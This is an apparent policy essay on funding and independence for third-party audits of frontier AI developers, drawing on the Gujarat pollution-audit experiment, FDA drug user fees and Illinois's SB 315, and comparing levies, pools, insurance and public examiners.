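Suppose that under the ordinary system an auditor who lies has a 2% chance of being caught and losing $10,000 of business. The expected penalty is $200, less than the $480 the client pays, so lying is profitable. If re-checks raise the chance to 20%, the expected penalty rises to $2,000, and lying to keep one client is no longer profitable. But if a reputation for leniency attracts five clients, it brings in $2,400, and the auditor still gains by lying. Assigning auditors at random makes that reputation worthless, because clients can't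 choose a lenient auditor.

Duflo and colleagues applied the parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Two other comparisons offer clues, but neither was randomised, and other changes could have played a part. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system.

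The researchers doubt that some parts would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for lenient ones. If auditors earned more but faced no re-checks, they could keep inventing readings.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would accept a levy to pay for stricter audits of itself.

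### Drug companies pay an examiner they cannot choose

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. Taxes once paid for nearly all of the FDA's reviews, and companies and patients complained that the reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews and hire more staff. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

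A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot choose its reviewers or take the application to a rival agency. An individual reviewer therefore has little to gain from pleasing the company, which keeps V low. The agency as a whole is less independent, because industry fees pay for about two thirds of its work on human drugs and a little under half of its total budget. The drug-fee law also expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal.

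Those goals include deadlines. The FDA at first promised to complete 90% of standard reviews within 12 months and 90% of priority reviews within six, and it later shortened the standard period to ten. The agency can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by turning it down or asking for more evidence.

In a 2002 report, GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was similar before the law (3.1%) and after it (3.5%). The fees may have helped mainly by paying for more reviewers. A 2003 study led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter linked faster reviews to having more staff, whoever paid for them. If that is right, tax money could have sped up reviews just as much, had Congress been willing to provide it.

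### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

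Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, the estimate implies about 10% for those approved just before a deadline, but the interval extends from under 3% to 36%.

FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, saying that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not show a significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by their conclusion. In 2012, he and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

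Even if the link is real, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with worrying evidence, so the riskiest drugs would tend to reach the deadline however carefully the agency worked. The studies are consistent with an effect of time pressure but cannot measure it as reliably as an experiment could. They also do not show that deadlines did more harm than good, because delaying a useful drug also harms patients.

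A fee-funded examiner for AI would face the same trade-off on a shorter timetable. The American government's voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days with certain models, compared with the FDA's ten months. An examiner with no deadline could hold up a useful product indefinitely, but a rigid deadline could let a developer gain by supplying evidence late. The FDA can extend its deadline by three months when a company submits major new data during a review, and an AI examiner could likewise add time when a developer replaces the version under test.

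Fees would at least raise enough money. Charging the FDA's fee of $4.3 million for each of ten AI models a year would bring in $43 million, more than four times the yearly budget of the American government's AI testing centre.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as substantially modelled on those of California and New York. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which neither of those states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

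The duty falls on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The act has two main rules on independence:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the results.

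The second rule forbids a bonus for a clean report but doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator has one if it relies on free tokens from a developer, as METR does for some of its work.

The Illinois act leaves V in the inequality high. Gujarat's ordinary system at least limited an auditor to three years in a row with the same plant, but the Illinois act sets no such limit. The act does little to raise q, because nobody has to re-check the auditor's work, although its protection for whistleblowers may help expose a false report. It also does little to raise F, because the fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on the developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes.

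In a hypothetical case where an audit contract is worth $2 million a year and a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $40 million to make a false report unprofitable. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, so a non-profit of that size could not pay such a penalty. Raising the chance of discovery to 20% would lower the necessary penalty to $10 million. This calculation leaves out professional pride, which matters a great deal to many evaluators, but a law that creates a market for audits also has to deter false reports from auditors who care less about the truth.

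The act does have some useful safeguards. The lead auditor must sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which a signature requirement improved the results. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the evidence reviewed. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

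However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but can first redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so they must rely largely on the developer's account of why it removed something.

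The audit is also narrower than a safety test. It checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main safety section, which requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer decides much of what the framework contains, so a company with vague promises may pass more easily than one with precise ones. Because the audit is annual, a developer can release several models between audits.

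Industry groups asked the governor to veto the bill. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, argued that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, objected to practical problems with the audit rules.

NetChoice had a reasonable point about standards but overstated the problem. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for judging frontier AI systems. However, a group of evaluators had already published a first standard, AEF-1, covering matters such as independence and access. An auditor can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding how safe an AI system ought to be. The delay until 2028 leaves time to develop better methods, though the act does not specify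 who should develop them.

### A levy, a pool or an assigned auditor

Much of the work on alternatives comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years. Its goal, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, is to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI studies audits and promotes standards for them, but does not conduct them. At its launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million and was seeking a total of $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*.

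One of AVERI's own donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and would probably benefit if audits became common. AVERI also accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, which METR refuses. Donors' interests matter less for a think tank than for an auditor, but AVERI helps decide what auditors should look for.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without a direct contract with the developer. They recommend none of them because there is little evidence about which would work, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Illinois instead wrote the existing system of direct contracts into law.

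Koivula and Tlaie make a more specific proposal for an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and the contributions would grow as the companies invested more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

A levy like this changes who pays, but someone still has to choose the auditor. The table separates the two questions.

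| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Levy without assignment | The developer | All developers, through a fund | Developers can still shop for leniency |
| Central pool with assignment | The pool's managers | All developers, through a fund | Industry may influence the managers |
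| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
| Public examiner | A government agency | Developers' fees or taxes | Political pressure and rigid deadlines |

Paying auditors through a fund while developers still choose them would appear to solve the Gujarat problem but leave it largely in place. A developer could not withhold the fee, but an auditor known for being strict would still get less work. A pool run by the Frontier Model Forum would have a similar weakness if its member companies could influence the assignments.

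Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That gives an insurer good reason to want an accurate audit, but only for losses up to the policy's limit. If a policy covers $500 million and an AI system causes $20 billion of damage, someone else bears the other $19.5 billion. Insurers are therefore better placed to pay for audits of ordinary business risks than of catastrophic ones.

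Governments could also assign auditors directly, as the European Commission already can for its own evaluations of AI models. From 2027, Illinois's emergency management agency will charge each large developer a proportional share of the cost of administering the act. The fee will cover only the state's own work, but the legislature could extend it to pay for the auditors and let the agency assign them.

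### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Cost is the weakest objection to a pool. Auditing six large developers would cost $36 million if each audit took 20 people a full year at $300,000 per person. Re-checking a fifth of the work might add $7 million. If the six paid an average of $30 million each into Koivula and Tlaie's fund, it would collect $180 million, five times the cost of the initial audits. A flat fee could burden smaller companies covered by the law, but a levy based on spending avoids that.

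The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. Kahn points out that the developers being audited often hire the people who would make good auditors. More money would help evaluators keep staff, but in the short term it might also drive up salaries without producing more auditors. Brundage suggests mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities.

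The shortage also makes random assignment less practical. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all qualified to measure the same pollutants. In AI, Apollo Research specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so randomly assigning either to audit a whole company would make little sense. An agency could instead assign a lead auditor from an approved list and let it hire specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. A three-year term would suit AI for that reason, provided the developer could not end it early or influence the next assignment.

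There are so few developers that auditors would depend on their clients even in an honest market. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a potential threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also work for other kinds of company. A pool would remove most of this dependence, because no single developer could withdraw its share of the money.

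Secrecy is the developers' best argument for choosing their own auditors. An audit may reveal how a company trains its models, and an assigned auditor might have ties to a competitor or poor security. Developers could reasonably be allowed to reject an auditor over a documented conflict of interest or security problem, with someone else judging the objection, but an unlimited veto would in effect let them choose the auditor again. Companies already let financial auditors and hired hackers see sensitive material under strict conditions, so confidentiality alone does not require developers to choose their own auditors.

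Re-checks threaten secrecy more, because a second group must see the same material. In Gujarat, a college could visit a plant ten days later and take another sample of its waste water. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, and the Illinois rules might not have allowed the first auditor to keep copies of what it read. Developers would have to preserve the tested version and the evidence on their own premises, so that a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests there. That team would need to take away only its results.
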